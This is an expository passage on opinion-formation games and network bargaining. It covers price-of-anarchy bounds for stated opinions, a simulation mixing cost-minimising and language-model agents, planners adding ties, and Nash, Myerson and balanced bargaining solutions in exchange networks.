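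The theorem guarantees that play comes close in one round, but not that it stays close, and Chen and colleagues leave lasting convergence to future work. The bound on how close play comes is also loose. It includes a tolerance $\epsilon$ divided by the size of the learning steps. The theorem requires a number of rounds that grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, and steps that shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of that number. The steps are then at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$, so the ratio can't fall towards zero, however long the game runs. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that opinions and ties settle down when people redraw their contacts at random.

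### Cost-minimisers and language models in one network

In every model so far, agents exchange only numbers. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, put agents that follow the K-nearest-neighbour game into the same network as agents run by a language model. The game agents average their contacts' stated opinions with their own private opinion. The language-model agents read their contacts' messages and write a reply, which a separate program scores on a scale from $-1$ to 1. After each round, every agent connects to the five others whose stated opinions are closest to its own private opinion.

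Jiang and colleagues took the private opinions from comments on gun control and abortion posted on Reddit in April 2019. Each population had 50 agents. They set the share of cost-minimising agents at nine levels, from none to all, and used three kinds of starting network, ten random seeds and both topics, for a total of 540 runs. They divided the social cost of each run by the lowest cost a planner could have achieved by choosing the opinions while keeping the same ties.

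| Share of cost-minimising agents | Social cost relative to the planner's | Variance of stated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| Seven eighths | 2.99 | 0.57 |
| Half | 5.25 | 0.47 |
| None | 5.56 | 0.30 |

Language-model agents thus ended up closer together but at a much higher cost. Six of them among 50 more than doubled the ratio. About half of the difference between the two pure populations came from disagreement with contacts, and the other half from agents stating opinions far from their private ones. Jiang and colleagues read this as a warning that a forum may appear to agree because its members no longer voice what they first thought.

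The warning is sensible, but the experiment gives it limited support. The ratio measures the language-model agents' behaviour against a cost function they weren't given. Some of their distance from their private opinions may also come from the measurement. Each private opinion is a precise score, but the agent starts from a text that the model wrote from a persona and one of five stance keywords. The scoring program also had a correlation of only 0.82 with its target in a test on 120 texts. All the language-model agents ran on Phi-4 with one style of prompt, and Jiang and colleagues list the lack of other models and of a human comparison as limitations.

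Echo chambers, in which agents mostly hear views like their own, formed in every kind of population, and the starting network made no detectable difference. Both results are expected, because the rule connects each agent to those with the nearest opinions and replaces all the original ties after the first round. The degree of separation between groups is more informative, because every population used the same rule. Separation was about twice as strong among the cost-minimisers, whose stubbornness kept them near their original views.

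All 540 runs met the researchers' criterion for settling down, but only 12 per cent of the populations made up entirely of cost-minimisers and 18 per cent of those made up entirely of language models reached a network that stopped changing. The rest kept swapping a few ties at a steady rate. Among the cost-minimisers, this might be because the game need not have a pure equilibrium, but it could also happen when the fifth and sixth closest opinions are almost equally close. Jiang and colleagues also extend the theorem of Chen and colleagues to mixed populations. The theorem assumes that every agent learns by optimistic gradient ascent, which neither kind of agent does in the simulations, so the evidence that these populations settle comes from the runs themselves.

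## Measuring what is lost when each node optimises alone

The price of anarchy measures how much people lose when each of them optimises alone. It is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost a planner could achieve, a ratio that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. A value of 1 means that people do as well on their own as a planner could make them do, while a value of 2 means that the worst equilibrium has twice the necessary social cost.

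### The three neighbours and the planner

With the quadratic cost on a fixed network there is only one equilibrium, so it is also the worst one. In it, Fay, Gus and Hal, who privately want 0, 1/2 and 1, state 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A planner would leave Gus where he is and move Fay and Hal closer to him, to 1/3 and 2/3.

| Stated opinions | Fay's cost | Gus's cost | Hal's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
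| Equilibrium: 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3/8 |
| Planner: 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.139 | 1/3 |

The price of anarchy is therefore $\frac{3/8}{1/3} = 9/8$. To see where the loss comes from, suppose Fay moves from 0.25 to 0.26. Her own cost rises by only 0.0002, because it is nearly flat around her best point. Gus's cost falls by 0.0049, about 25 times as much. Fay ignores this side effect, which economists call an externality, so she stops too soon, and so does Hal. Gus can't make up for them, since any step towards one takes him away from the other.

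The planner's solution leaves Fay and Hal each worse off by 0.014 and Gus better off by 0.069, so Gus could compensate both and still be better off. Without compensation, Fay and Hal would have no reason to accept the solution.

### Why 9/8 is the worst case for mutual ties

Bindel and colleagues proved that no network of mutual ties does worse than this street, whatever the private opinions and whatever the non-negative weights. A short argument already gives a limit of 2. The potential function $\Phi$ counts each tie once and the social cost $c$ counts it twice, so $c$ is at least $\Phi$ and at most $2\Phi$. The equilibrium $x$ minimises $\Phi$. If $y$ is the planner's choice, then

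$$c(x) \le 2\Phi(x) \le 2\Phi(y) \le 2c(y).$$

The exact bound is harder to derive. The equilibrium is $x = (L+I)^{-1}s$, where $L$ is the Laplacian. The planner counts each tie twice, which has the same effect as doubling its weight, so the planner's choice is $y = (2L+I)^{-1}s$.

When ties are mutual, $L$ is symmetric, so any list of private opinions is a sum of perpendicular patterns called eigenvectors. Multiplying a pattern by $L$ only rescales it, by a number $\mu \ge 0$ called its eigenvalue. The street has three patterns: $(1,1,1)$ with $\mu = 0$, $(-1,0,1)$ with $\mu = 1$, and $(1,-2,1)$ with $\mu = 3$.

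This makes it possible to work out the costs one pattern at a time. The equilibrium multiplies a pattern by $1/(1+\mu)$, and the planner multiplies it by $1/(1+2\mu)$. For a pattern whose squared entries add up to 1, the social costs are

$$\text{equilibrium: } \frac{\mu^2 + 2\mu}{(1+\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{planner: } \frac{2\mu}{1+2\mu},$$

and dividing one by the other gives

$$1 + \frac{\mu}{2(1+\mu)^2}.$$

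Since $(1+\mu)^2 - 4\mu = (1-\mu)^2$ is never negative, the fraction is at most 1/8, and it reaches 1/8 only at $\mu = 1$. Because the patterns are at right angles, the cost of a mixture is the sum of its patterns' costs. The mixture's ratio is therefore a weighted average of the patterns' ratios, so it is at most 9/8.

The street reaches the 9/8 limit because its private opinions are 1/2 for everybody plus half of $(-1,0,1)$, whose eigenvalue is exactly 1. If Gus privately wanted 1 and his neighbours both wanted 0, only the pattern with $\mu = 3$ would matter, and the ratio would be 1.094. For Dee and Eli, $\mu = 2$ and the ratio is 10/9. Multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies every $\mu$ by the same constant, so any network with at least one tie can reach 9/8 if its weights are scaled correctly. The loss shrinks towards zero when ties are very weak, because people hardly affect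 one another, and when ties are very strong, because people agree almost completely without a planner.

Bindel and colleagues show that the bound still holds if people differ in how much they care about their own opinions, if some have no intrinsic opinion, or if some, such as newspapers, never change what they state. In *Opinion Formation Games with Aggregation and Negative Influence*, Epitropou, Fotakis and colleagues assume that people also want the public average to be close to their own view, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If ties are mutual and the weights people put on their own view and on the average are the same for everyone, the bound is 9/8 plus a term that shrinks with the square of the number of people.

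### Leaders who don't listen

With one-way ties, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Suppose ten followers privately hold 0 and each listens to one leader with weight 1. The leader privately holds 1 and listens to nobody, so she states 1. Each follower states 1/2 and bears a cost of $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$, for a total of 5. If the leader stated 0 instead, the followers would also state 0, and the total would be her own cost of 1. The lowest possible total is 5/6, reached when she states 1/6 and the followers state 1/12. The price of anarchy is therefore $5/(5/6) = 6$, and with $n$ followers it is $1 + n/2$.

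The externality has the same source as Fay's, but here one person imposes it on ten others and feels none of their discomfort. The short argument for a limit of 2 also fails, because the equilibrium does not minimise any potential function.

Limiting each person to a few followers doesn't restore a bound on the loss. Bindel and colleagues describe a tree in which the person at the top holds opinion 1, everyone else holds 0, and each person listens only to the one directly above. People $i$ levels down state $2^{-i}$ and each bear a cost of $2 \times 4^{-i}$. If everybody has four followers, each level has four times as many people as the one above, so every level below the top adds a total cost of 2. If everybody has eight followers, each level adds twice as much as the one above. In both cases a planner could keep the total cost to at most 1 by having everyone state 0, so the loss grows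 with the size of the tree.

If everybody in a network listens to as many people as listen to them, the price of anarchy is at most one more than the largest number of people anyone listens to. For a ring in which each person listens only to the next, the bound is 2, and large rings come close to it. Chen, Chen and Lu (2016), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class*, relax this condition. They show that the price of anarchy is at most $1 + 1/\epsilon$ if each person's total weight on others and on her own view is at least $1+\epsilon$ times the weight others give her. The leader is far from meeting this condition, because others give her a weight of 10 and her own total is 1. Even a slight violation can remove the bound. In a tree where everybody has one or two followers, and the average is only just above one, the loss can grow without limit, though slowly.

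### Ties that weaken with disagreement

Bhawalkar and colleagues let the strength of a mutual tie depend on the opinions at its two ends. Instead of the square, the cost of a gap $d$ can be a general power,

$$|d|^p = |d|^{p-2} \times d^2.$$

This amounts to a squared cost weighted by $|d|^{p-2}$. When $p$ is below 2, the weight falls as the gap $|d|$ grows, so people give less weight to friends whose views are further from their own. If the same power applies to gaps from a person's own view, the worst cases are as follows.

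| Power $p$ | Largest price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.986 |
| 1.062 | 1.647 |
| 1.5 | 1.188 |
| 2 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.083 |
| 32 | 1.064 |

Discounting distant friends therefore increases the possible loss. By the same argument as before, the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any smooth convex cost, meaning one whose slope never falls as the gap grows.

At $p = 1$, where people take medians, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost has no limit. Suppose three friends all privately hold 0 but all state 1. Nobody gains by moving alone, so they stay at a social cost of 3, although it would be 0 if they all stated 0. Bhawalkar and colleagues also describe two camps that state different views even though everyone in both privately holds the same one. This happens because each person has slightly more ties inside her own camp than outside it.

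The jump from nearly 2 to no limit comes partly from using the worst equilibrium. At $p = 1.001$ there is one equilibrium, in which the three friends state 0. At $p = 1$ there are many, including the one in which everybody states 0 at no cost. A related ratio, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead and would show no loss for the three friends. They reach that equilibrium immediately if they begin by stating their private views. The median rule predicted people's answers better than averaging did in the guessing experiments, so the evidence doesn't favour the cost on which the reassuring figure of 9/8 depends. How much people with median-like habits lose depends largely on the opinions they state first.

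The bounds also hold when opinions cover several topics. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) represents each opinion as a list of numbers, one per topic, so that someone's view on parking can affect how a neighbour sees cycle lanes. When costs are powers of the distance between two lists, the worst cases are exactly the same as for one topic, and they stay the same if groups of friends cooperate to minimise their joint cost.

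Banihashem and colleagues also found that steeper costs don't bring the worst-case loss down to zero, despite the trend in the table. For every smooth convex cost, some network has a price of anarchy that is at least, or arbitrarily close to, $2/(e \ln 2)$, or about 1.06. Three people are enough to show this. All these results assume mutual ties and equal costs at both ends. The upper limits also require convex costs, and without convexity the loss can be unbounded even for one topic. The upper limits therefore don't cover Tia, Una and Vic, whose cost of disagreement stops growing once they drop a tie.

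### Choosing whom to listen to

In the K-nearest-neighbour game, people choose their contacts and ties run one way, so we might expect large losses, as in the leader's example. Bhawalkar and colleagues found that the size of the loss depends on stubbornness, $\rho$, the weight of a person's own view relative to that of all her contacts together. When $\rho$ is above 1, the price of anarchy has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of contacts. This bound is 12 for $\rho = 2$ and less than 2 for $\rho = 11$. The proof relies partly on the fact that, on a line, each private view is among the $K$ nearest for at most $2K$ other people. When $\rho$ is at most 1, the price of anarchy is at least $1/\rho^2$.

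An example with one contact each and $\rho = 1/2$ shows how people can end up with the wrong contacts. Two people privately hold 0, one holds 0.42, one holds 0.58 and two hold 1. In one equilibrium, the person at 0.42 listens to someone at 0 and states 0.14, while the person at 0.58 listens to someone at 1 and states 0.86. Each middle person's stated opinion is then further from the other's private view than the nearer extreme is, so neither switches, and their total cost is 0.118. A planner minimising total cost would have them listen to each other and state about 0.49 and 0.51, at a cost of 0.006, about a twentieth as much. Listening to each other is also an equilibrium, in which they state 0.484 and 0.516 at a cost only 8 per cent above the planner's. Most of the loss in the first equilibrium comes from who listens to whom, and very little from people moving too little towards their contacts.

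This affects how to interpret the ratio of 1.14 that Jiang and colleagues measured for cost-minimising agents. Their agents had a stubbornness between 0.3 and 0.7, for which the theoretical worst case is at least 2. But their planner could change only the opinions, not the ties that had formed. That method would give a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 21 for the bad equilibrium of the six people. The measured ratio shows that the agents used their ties fairly efficiently, but not whether those ties were good.

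The results also depend on how a person's disagreements are combined into a cost. *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2017) keeps the nearest-neighbour rule but defines a person's cost as the largest gap between her stated opinion and either her own view or a contact's stated opinion. One person can therefore determine the whole cost of many others by being their most distant contact. With one contact each, the price of anarchy is exactly 3. With $k$ contacts, where $k$ is at least 3, it is between $k+1$ and $4(k+1)$, and even the best equilibrium can have a cost $(k+1)/3$ times the optimum.

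### A planner who adds ties

Adding a tie can't lower the minimum social cost, because it only adds another squared term to that cost. But it can lower the social cost at equilibrium by moving the equilibrium.

Suppose the planner has the leader listen to one of her ten followers, with weight 1. She now averages her own 1 with the follower's opinion, and the opinions settle at 2/3 for her and 1/3 for every follower. The social cost falls from 5 to $22/9$, or about 2.4. If she listens to all ten with weight 1, she states 1/6 and the cost is 0.90. Bindel and colleagues also show how to calculate the best weight for a single new tie. Here it is about 12.7, which lowers the cost to about 0.90, roughly the same as listening to all ten.

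Adding ties to a network $G$ can divide its equilibrium cost by at most the price of anarchy of $G$, because the equilibrium cost of the new network $G'$ is at least the optimal cost of $G'$, which is at least the optimal cost of $G$. When all ties are mutual, adding ties saves at most a ninth of the equilibrium cost, so a planner has much more to gain where some people influence many others but listen to few.

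Bindel and colleagues prove that choosing the best ties is NP-hard when all new ties must start from one person, when all must lead to one person, or when the planner must add exactly $k$ ties. The case of ties from one person shows why. Suppose the planner ignores the leader's own discomfort and wants her to state exactly 0, so that the followers have no cost. She holds 1, so the planner must find new contacts for her whose fixed views add up to exactly $-1$. With many candidates, this is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total.

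The planner can nevertheless come within a fixed factor of the best result by adding a tie in the opposite direction for every one-way tie. The new network has only mutual ties, so its equilibrium cost is at most 9/8 of its optimum. That optimum is at most twice the original network's, because the added ties at most double each disagreement term. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most $9/8 \times 2 = 9/4$ of the original optimum, which no set of additions could beat. In the leader example, the leader would listen to all ten followers, and the resulting cost of 0.90 is only 8 per cent above the optimum of 5/6. Bindel and colleagues left open whether finding the exact best set is hard when the planner may add any number of ties anywhere. A website using this method would have to persuade its most popular users to read the posts of everyone who follows them.

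### What the social cost counts as a harm

These planners all minimise the same sum. A planner who could also remove ties would remove them all, because everyone would then state their private view and the social cost would be zero. The quadratic cost includes the discomfort of disagreeing with friends but no benefit from having them, so it can be used to compare sets of opinions on a given network but not to judge whether a tie is worth having.

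The sum also treats moderation as a loss. When ties are mutual and everybody gives their own view a weight of 1, the cost formula for a pattern can be rewritten as $1 - 1/(1+\mu)^2$. Adding up the patterns gives

$$c(x) = \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 - \sum_i (x_i - \bar s)^2,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average private opinion, which is also the average stated opinion at equilibrium. The social cost is exactly the amount by which conversation narrows the spread of opinions. For Fay, Gus and Hal, the spread falls from 1/2 to 1/8, and the difference is the 3/8 they bear. Jiang and colleagues prove a related result for any network and any way of forming opinions: if stated opinions are more concentrated than private ones, there is a minimum cost that grows with the difference. Some of the high cost in their language-model populations, whose opinions drew closest together, therefore follows from the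 definition.

Someone worried about polarisation would count the spread of opinions itself as a harm. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2017) does this with an index that adds the squared distances of stated opinions from their average to the squared gaps in opinion across ties, counting each tie once. Suppose three people privately hold opinions 0, 0 and 1, and a website can introduce one pair of them.

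| Pair introduced | Stated opinions | Social cost | Spread of opinions | Gaps across ties | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two who agree | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Two who disagree | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

A planner who minimises social cost introduces the two who agree and leaves the third person alone, whereas one who minimises the index does the opposite. According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview* (2025), Wang and Kleinberg proved that link recommendations never raise the index, although they can raise polarisation taken alone. Finding the $k$ ties that lower the index most is a combinatorial problem, and *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) uses a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever tie lowers it most. The index is also biased because it ignores people's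 discomfort at leaving their private views, so a group pressed into stating the same opinion would score zero, the best possible value.

Both measures take intrinsic opinions as given, whether or not they are true. Suppose the leader and her ten followers are discussing whether the village well is contaminated, and she holds 1 because she has tested the water. The planner would still have her state 1/6, because ten uninformed people find her result uncomfortable. Treating every private view as equally worthy is defensible on a question of taste, such as how many trees to plant, but on a question of fact, minimising the social cost can require the one person who knows the answer to mislead the others. If people come to believe what they say, as in Bolletta and Pin's model, the discomfort of leaving an old view also fades, and a calculation that still counts it overstates the loss.

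Adding up costs also requires a common unit, which can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose Gus minds leaving his own view and disagreeing with his neighbours ten times as much as Fay and Hal do. Multiplying his whole cost by ten doesn't change his best response, so the three still state 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. But the social cost at equilibrium is now 1.5, and the planner can reduce it to 0.46, so the price of anarchy rises from 9/8 to 3.3. It grows without limit as the multiplier on Gus's cost increases. The bound for mutual ties assumes that a disagreement hurts both sides equally, and observing what the neighbours say can't confirm this.

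A ratio is also informative only when the totals are measured from a meaningful zero. If each neighbour bore a further cost of 1 for attending the meeting, whatever they said there, the planner would save as much as before, but the ratio would fall from 1.125 to 1.0125. When nodes choose ties, totals can be zero or negative, and the ratio may be undefined. The four freelancers' efficient but unstable star was worth 0.9 in total and their stable empty network was worth 0, so their loss can be given only as the difference, 0.9.

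## When the value of a tie must be bargained over

The four freelancers could not keep their best network because Ola, at the centre of the star, got too little back for maintaining three ties. In that model, each person keeps whatever benefits reach them. Friends often accept this, but firms pay commissions, states offer concessions and colleagues trade favours. Once people can make such transfers, the two parties to a tie have to agree on how to divide its value, and the division affects which ties they want to keep.

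### Two people and a gain to divide

Suppose Ola and Pia can take on a joint job that pays 10. If they can't agree on a split, each has an outside option: other work worth 3 for Ola and 1 for Pia. Any split that gives Ola at least 3 and Pia at least 1 leaves neither worse off than no deal, so self-interest alone rules out few splits. Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Bargaining and Intermediation in Networks* that the economist Francis Edgeworth called this the "indeterminacy of contract".

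John Nash proposed an answer in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If Ola gets $x$, the product is $(x-3)(10-x-1)$, which is highest at $x = 6$, so Pia gets 4. In general, for a deal worth $v$ and outside options $a_i$ and $a_j$, person $i$ gets

$$a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(v - a_i - a_j),$$

which is the outside option plus half of what is left after both outside options. If Ola's other work were worth 5 instead of 3, she would get 7 from the joint job. She keeps half of any improvement in her outside option, even though she never takes it up.

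Nash chose the product because it is the only rule that meets four conditions: no other agreement is better for both sides, people in identical positions get the same, removing unchosen options does not change the result, and neither does changing the units of one person's payoff. Because of the last condition, the solution needs no common unit of payoff, unlike the social cost. Multiplying Ola's gains by ten multiplies the product by ten at every split, so the same split still gives the largest product. Chakraborty and Kearns, in *Bargaining Solutions in a Social Network*, contrast this with the proportional solution, which maximises the smaller of the two gains and so compares one person's payoff with another's.

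A modeller can also give the two sides different bargaining weights by raising each side's gain to a power. With weights of 2/3 for Ola and 1/3 for Pia, Ola would get 4 of the 6 left over after their original outside options, and Pia would get 2.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the bargaining process that Nash's rule leaves out. Two people take turns proposing a split of 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value of what they get by a discount factor $\beta$ below 1. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept now instead of waiting to propose. If both are equally patient, the first proposer gets $1/(1+\beta)$, which is 0.526 when $\beta = 0.9$, and the other accepts at once. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and each share approaches half, which is Nash's solution when neither has an outside option.

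### Paying Ola to stay

In the star with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, Ola gets $-0.3$ and the others get 0.4 each. If each of the others paid her between 0.1 and 0.4, both people in each tie would be willing to keep it. Bargaining theory gives a way to choose a payment within this range.

Jackson and Wolinsky use a condition called equal bargaining power, which Roger Myerson had introduced in an earlier model of communication. Let $Y_i(g)$ be what node $i$ gets from network $g$ after all transfers. For every tie $ij$,

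$$Y_i(g) - Y_i(g-ij) = Y_j(g) - Y_j(g-ij),$$

so both ends would lose the same amount if the tie broke. Each connected group must also share out exactly the value it creates. Together, these two conditions determine everybody's payoff, and the result is called the Myerson value.

For the star, the calculation starts with one tie and adds the others. One tie has a total value of $-0.2$, so each end gets $-0.1$. With two ties the total is 0.1. If Ola's payoff is now $Y_O$ and the newcomer's is $Y_N$, Ola gains $Y_O + 0.1$ from her second tie, and the newcomer, who has 0 without it, gains $Y_N$. Setting these gains equal and dividing the total among the three people gives Ola about $-0.033$ and each outer person about 0.067. With three ties the total is 0.9. The same steps give $Y_O + 0.033 = Y_N$, so Ola gets 0.2 and each outer person gets about 0.233. To reach this split, each outer person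 transfers about 0.167 to Ola.

The same figures come from a different calculation, in which the four people arrive in a random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the value that those present can create. Ola adds 0 if she arrives first, $-0.2$ if second, 0.1 if third and 0.9 if last, which averages to 0.2. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of any group.

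The star is now pairwise stable. Either person in a tie would lose 0.233 by cutting it. If Pia and Rik formed a tie, each one's payoff would fall from 0.233 to $-0.033$, because the tie would cost them 1.2 in total and replace an indirect connection already worth 0.5. The line of four is also pairwise stable, with payoffs of about 0.196 for each middle person and 0.129 for each person at an end.

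The empty network is also stable, because a first tie still leaves both people at $-0.1$. If two of the freelancers made that tie anyway, a third would gain by joining, then a fourth, and bargaining would lead to a star or a line. Rik and Sam would benefit if Ola and Pia made the first tie, but cannot pay them to do so, because transfers in this model come only from people already in the group.

The payment depends on what people expect to happen if bargaining breaks down. The Myerson value assumes that if Pia left, Ola would renegotiate with Rik and Sam, whose payments would fall from 0.167 to 0.083 because they could no longer reach Pia. If those payments stayed the same, equal gains for Ola and Pia would require a payment of 0.25, and Ola would get 0.45 in total. A modeller who observes only the ties can't tell which outcome Ola and Pia expect.

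### Bargained shares and inefficient networks

Jackson points out that equal bargaining power requires two people to gain equally from their tie, but doesn't require them to split everything the tie adds to the total. If the tie between Ola and Pia broke, the total would fall by 0.8, of which Ola and Pia would lose 0.467 together and Rik and Sam would lose the other 0.333. Two people who bargain over a tie still ignore its effects on everyone else, just as Fay ignored Gus when she chose what to say.

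Transfers can therefore make a good network unstable. For example, with three people, $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, the best network is a line, which has a total payoff of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for a triangle.

| | Middle person | Each end | Each person in a triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without transfers | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| With equal bargaining power | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.4 |

Without transfers, the two ends have no reason to form a tie with each other. With transfers, each end pays the middle person 0.083 for connecting them, so they would rather have their own tie. Forming it raises each end's payoff by 0.033 but lowers the total by 0.1. With transfers and $\delta = 0.5$, the triangle is the only stable network for any cost between 0.25 and 0.333.

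An employer can have a similar motive. In another of Jackson and Wolinsky's examples, the three people are workers, the ties are the channels they coordinate through, and each worker bargains for half of what the firm would lose if that worker quit. With the same numbers, the firm's profit is 0.392 with the line and 0.4 with the triangle. The firm prefers the less productive triangle because no worker in it is hard to do without.

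Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no other way of dividing the value avoids the problem in general. Suppose that for three people a single tie is worth 1, two ties are worth 1.1 and three ties are worth 1. The division must treat people in identical positions alike, and each connected group must keep what it creates. A pair then gets 1/2 each, and the members of a triangle get 1/3 each. The line is the best network, but its middle person must get at least 1/2 or she will cut a tie. This leaves at most 0.3 for each end, so both ends gain by forming the third tie, and no division of the 1.1 makes the line stable.

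The proof depends on groups keeping their own value. If the whole society instead shared its total equally, everybody would want the network with the highest total, and that network would be stable. But people with no ties would then receive a share of what others produce. As Jackson notes, the members of a group that shares its value with outsiders could all do better by breaking away. Equal sharing is also nearly the only rule that works for every possible pattern of values, under some further conditions, including that the rule ignores the value of ties nobody has formed.

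By the theorem, every such rule fails for some pattern of values, but bargaining can still work for others. In the four freelancers' case, it made the best network stable when it had been unstable before. Transfers help when the centre of a star gives more than it gets, because they make up the difference. If the centre already gets a fair return, bargaining lets it use its position to demand more.

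### One deal each

In an exchange network, the value comes from separate deals, whereas so far it has come from the whole network. Two people with a tie can share some profit $v_{ij}$ if they deal with each other, and each person can close only one deal. A house seller, a job applicant and someone looking for a flatmate are roughly in this position. The model must predict who deals with whom and on what terms.

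Let $\gamma_i$ be what node $i$ earns. An outcome is *stable* if the earnings of every pair with a tie satisfy

$$\gamma_i + \gamma_j \ge v_{ij}.$$

An outcome is stable if no two people could both do better by leaving their present partners and dealing with each other. More than one outcome is usually stable. For example, if two people can make one deal worth 1 and have no alternatives, any division of it is stable.

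A *balanced* outcome is a stable one in which every pair that deals splits by the Nash bargaining solution, with outside options that come from the rest of the network. If $i$ deals with $j$, then $i$'s outside option is the most she could keep by offering some other contact $k$ just what $k$ already earns:

$$a_i = \max\big(0,\ \max_{k \ne j}\,(v_{ik} - \gamma_k)\big).$$

Balance requires $\gamma_i - a_i = \gamma_j - a_j$ when $i$ and $j$ make a deal, where $\gamma_i$ is what $i$ earns and $a_i$ is the most $i$ could get elsewhere. Suppose Ola can split 2 with Pia or 1 with Rik, and Pia and Rik have no tie. Ola deals with Pia, and Rik earns nothing. Ola could get 1 from Rik, so she and Pia split the remaining 1 equally, which gives Ola 1.5 and Pia 0.5. Stability alone would let Ola have anything from 1 to 2.

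From here on, every deal is worth 1. In a line of three people, the middle person can deal with only one end, so the other end earns 0. Stability then requires the middle person to earn at least 1, the whole value of her deal, because otherwise she and the person left out could both gain by dealing with each other. The end person who deals with her therefore also earns 0.

Now put all four freelancers in a line, with Pia next to Ola, Ola next to Rik, and Rik next to Sam. Ola and Rik can't deal with each other in a stable outcome, because Pia and Sam would earn 0 and stability would then require Ola and Rik to earn at least 1 each. So Ola deals with Pia and Rik deals with Sam. Pia has no alternative, while Ola could go to Rik and keep $1 - \gamma_R$. Balance between Ola and Pia gives

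$$\gamma_O - (1-\gamma_R) = 1 - \gamma_O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma_O = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma_R.$$

By symmetry $\gamma_R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma_O$, so both equal 2/3. Pia and Sam get 1/3 each. Having a second contact helps Ola much less than in the line of three, because Rik can also make a deal with someone else.

In a triangle, no outcome is stable, because one person is always left out with nothing and can offer one of the other two a better deal. Sotomayor showed that a stable outcome exists exactly when letting people close fractions of deals wouldn't raise the highest possible total. Each person's fractions can add up to at most one. In the triangle, fractions would raise the total from 1 to 1.5, because each pair could close half a deal. Networks of buyers and sellers always meet the condition. Kleinberg and Tardos later proved that a balanced outcome exists whenever a stable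 one does.

A network can have more than one balanced outcome. If Pia and Sam also have a tie, the four freelancers form a ring. Suppose Pia and Rik each get $x$, while Ola and Sam each get $1-x$. Everyone's outside option then equals what they already earn, so both sides of each deal gain nothing over it. The outcome is balanced for every $x$ from 0 to 1, so the theory doesn't determine how the deals are divided.

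Limiting each person to one deal makes network position matter much more. Chakraborty and Kearns let people close a deal on every tie they have. If an extra unit of money is worth the same to people however much they already have, every deal is split equally, whatever the network looks like. Having other contacts gives no leverage, because a person doesn't have to give up one deal to get another. Position does matter if extra money is worth less to people who already have more. With a payoff of $\log(1+\text{money})$, the middle person in a line of three gets about 0.51 of each of her two deals, which is a small advantage compared with getting all of one deal when each person is limited to one.

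### Finding the split by exchanging offers

Computing the balanced outcome requires knowing the whole network, and Ola may not even know that Sam exists. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2014) describes a process in which people need only local information. In every round, each person tells each contact the best offer they have from anyone else. Each pair then applies Nash's rule to their tie, using these offers as the outside options, which gives new offers.

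In the line of four, nobody has an alternative at first, so every offer is 1/2. Ola then tells Pia that Rik has offered 1/2, and Pia raises her offer to 0.75. Rik hears about that offer and has a similar one from Sam, so in the next round Rik and Ola offer each other only 0.25. This weakens Ola's position with Pia, whose offer falls to 0.625. Pia's offers over the first eight rounds are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.625, 0.625, 0.6875, 0.6875 and 0.656, approaching 2/3 from both sides.

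Bayati and colleagues prove that the process converges to a balanced outcome whenever one exists, and that it gets close quickly. Speed matters because the time it takes to agree on the price of a house shouldn't depend much on the size of the town. For an earlier process by Azar and colleagues, the proven bound on convergence time grew exponentially with the size of the network. That process also decided who would deal with whom before anyone discussed terms, and people who are already committed to a partner have lost their leverage. In the newer process, people must adjust their estimates only part of the way in each round, because otherwise offers can oscillate forever in rings with an even number of people.

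The people in this process follow a rule and don't try to gain by breaking it. Two people with a deal worth 1 and no alternatives would get 1/2 each, but if one falsely convinced the other that they had an alternative worth 0.4, that person would get 0.7. The result explains how honest people with little information could reach a balanced outcome. It doesn't show that strategic people would, and bargaining theory is usually applied to people who are trying to get the better of each other.

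### Bargainers who plan ahead

Models with fully strategic bargainers often predict different shares. Corominas-Bosch extended Rubinstein's alternating offers to buyers and sellers in a network. All the sellers name prices at once, and each buyer may accept a price from a seller they have a tie with. Those who trade leave, and in the next round the buyers name prices. Wolitzky explains that anyone who could be left out when as many deals as possible take place gets 0, anyone with a tie to such a person gets 1, and everyone else gets about half.

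*Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2009) models a market whose network stays the same as people come and go. In each period, one tie and one of the two people it connects are picked at random, and that person proposes how to split the tie's value. If the other accepts, both leave and two new people take their positions. Manea shows that for any given level of patience, each position has only one possible equilibrium payoff.

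The payoffs of very patient people follow from a count of who is scarce. Take a group of people who have no ties with one another, and divide the number of their contacts by the number of people in the group. Manea calls the result the shortage ratio. The largest group with the lowest ratio is in the weakest position. If that ratio is below 1, then $e$ such people with $p$ contacts among them get

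$$\frac{p}{p+e}$$

each, and their contacts get the rest of each deal. The calculation removes these people and repeats for the remaining network until no group has a ratio below 1. Everyone left gets 1/2.

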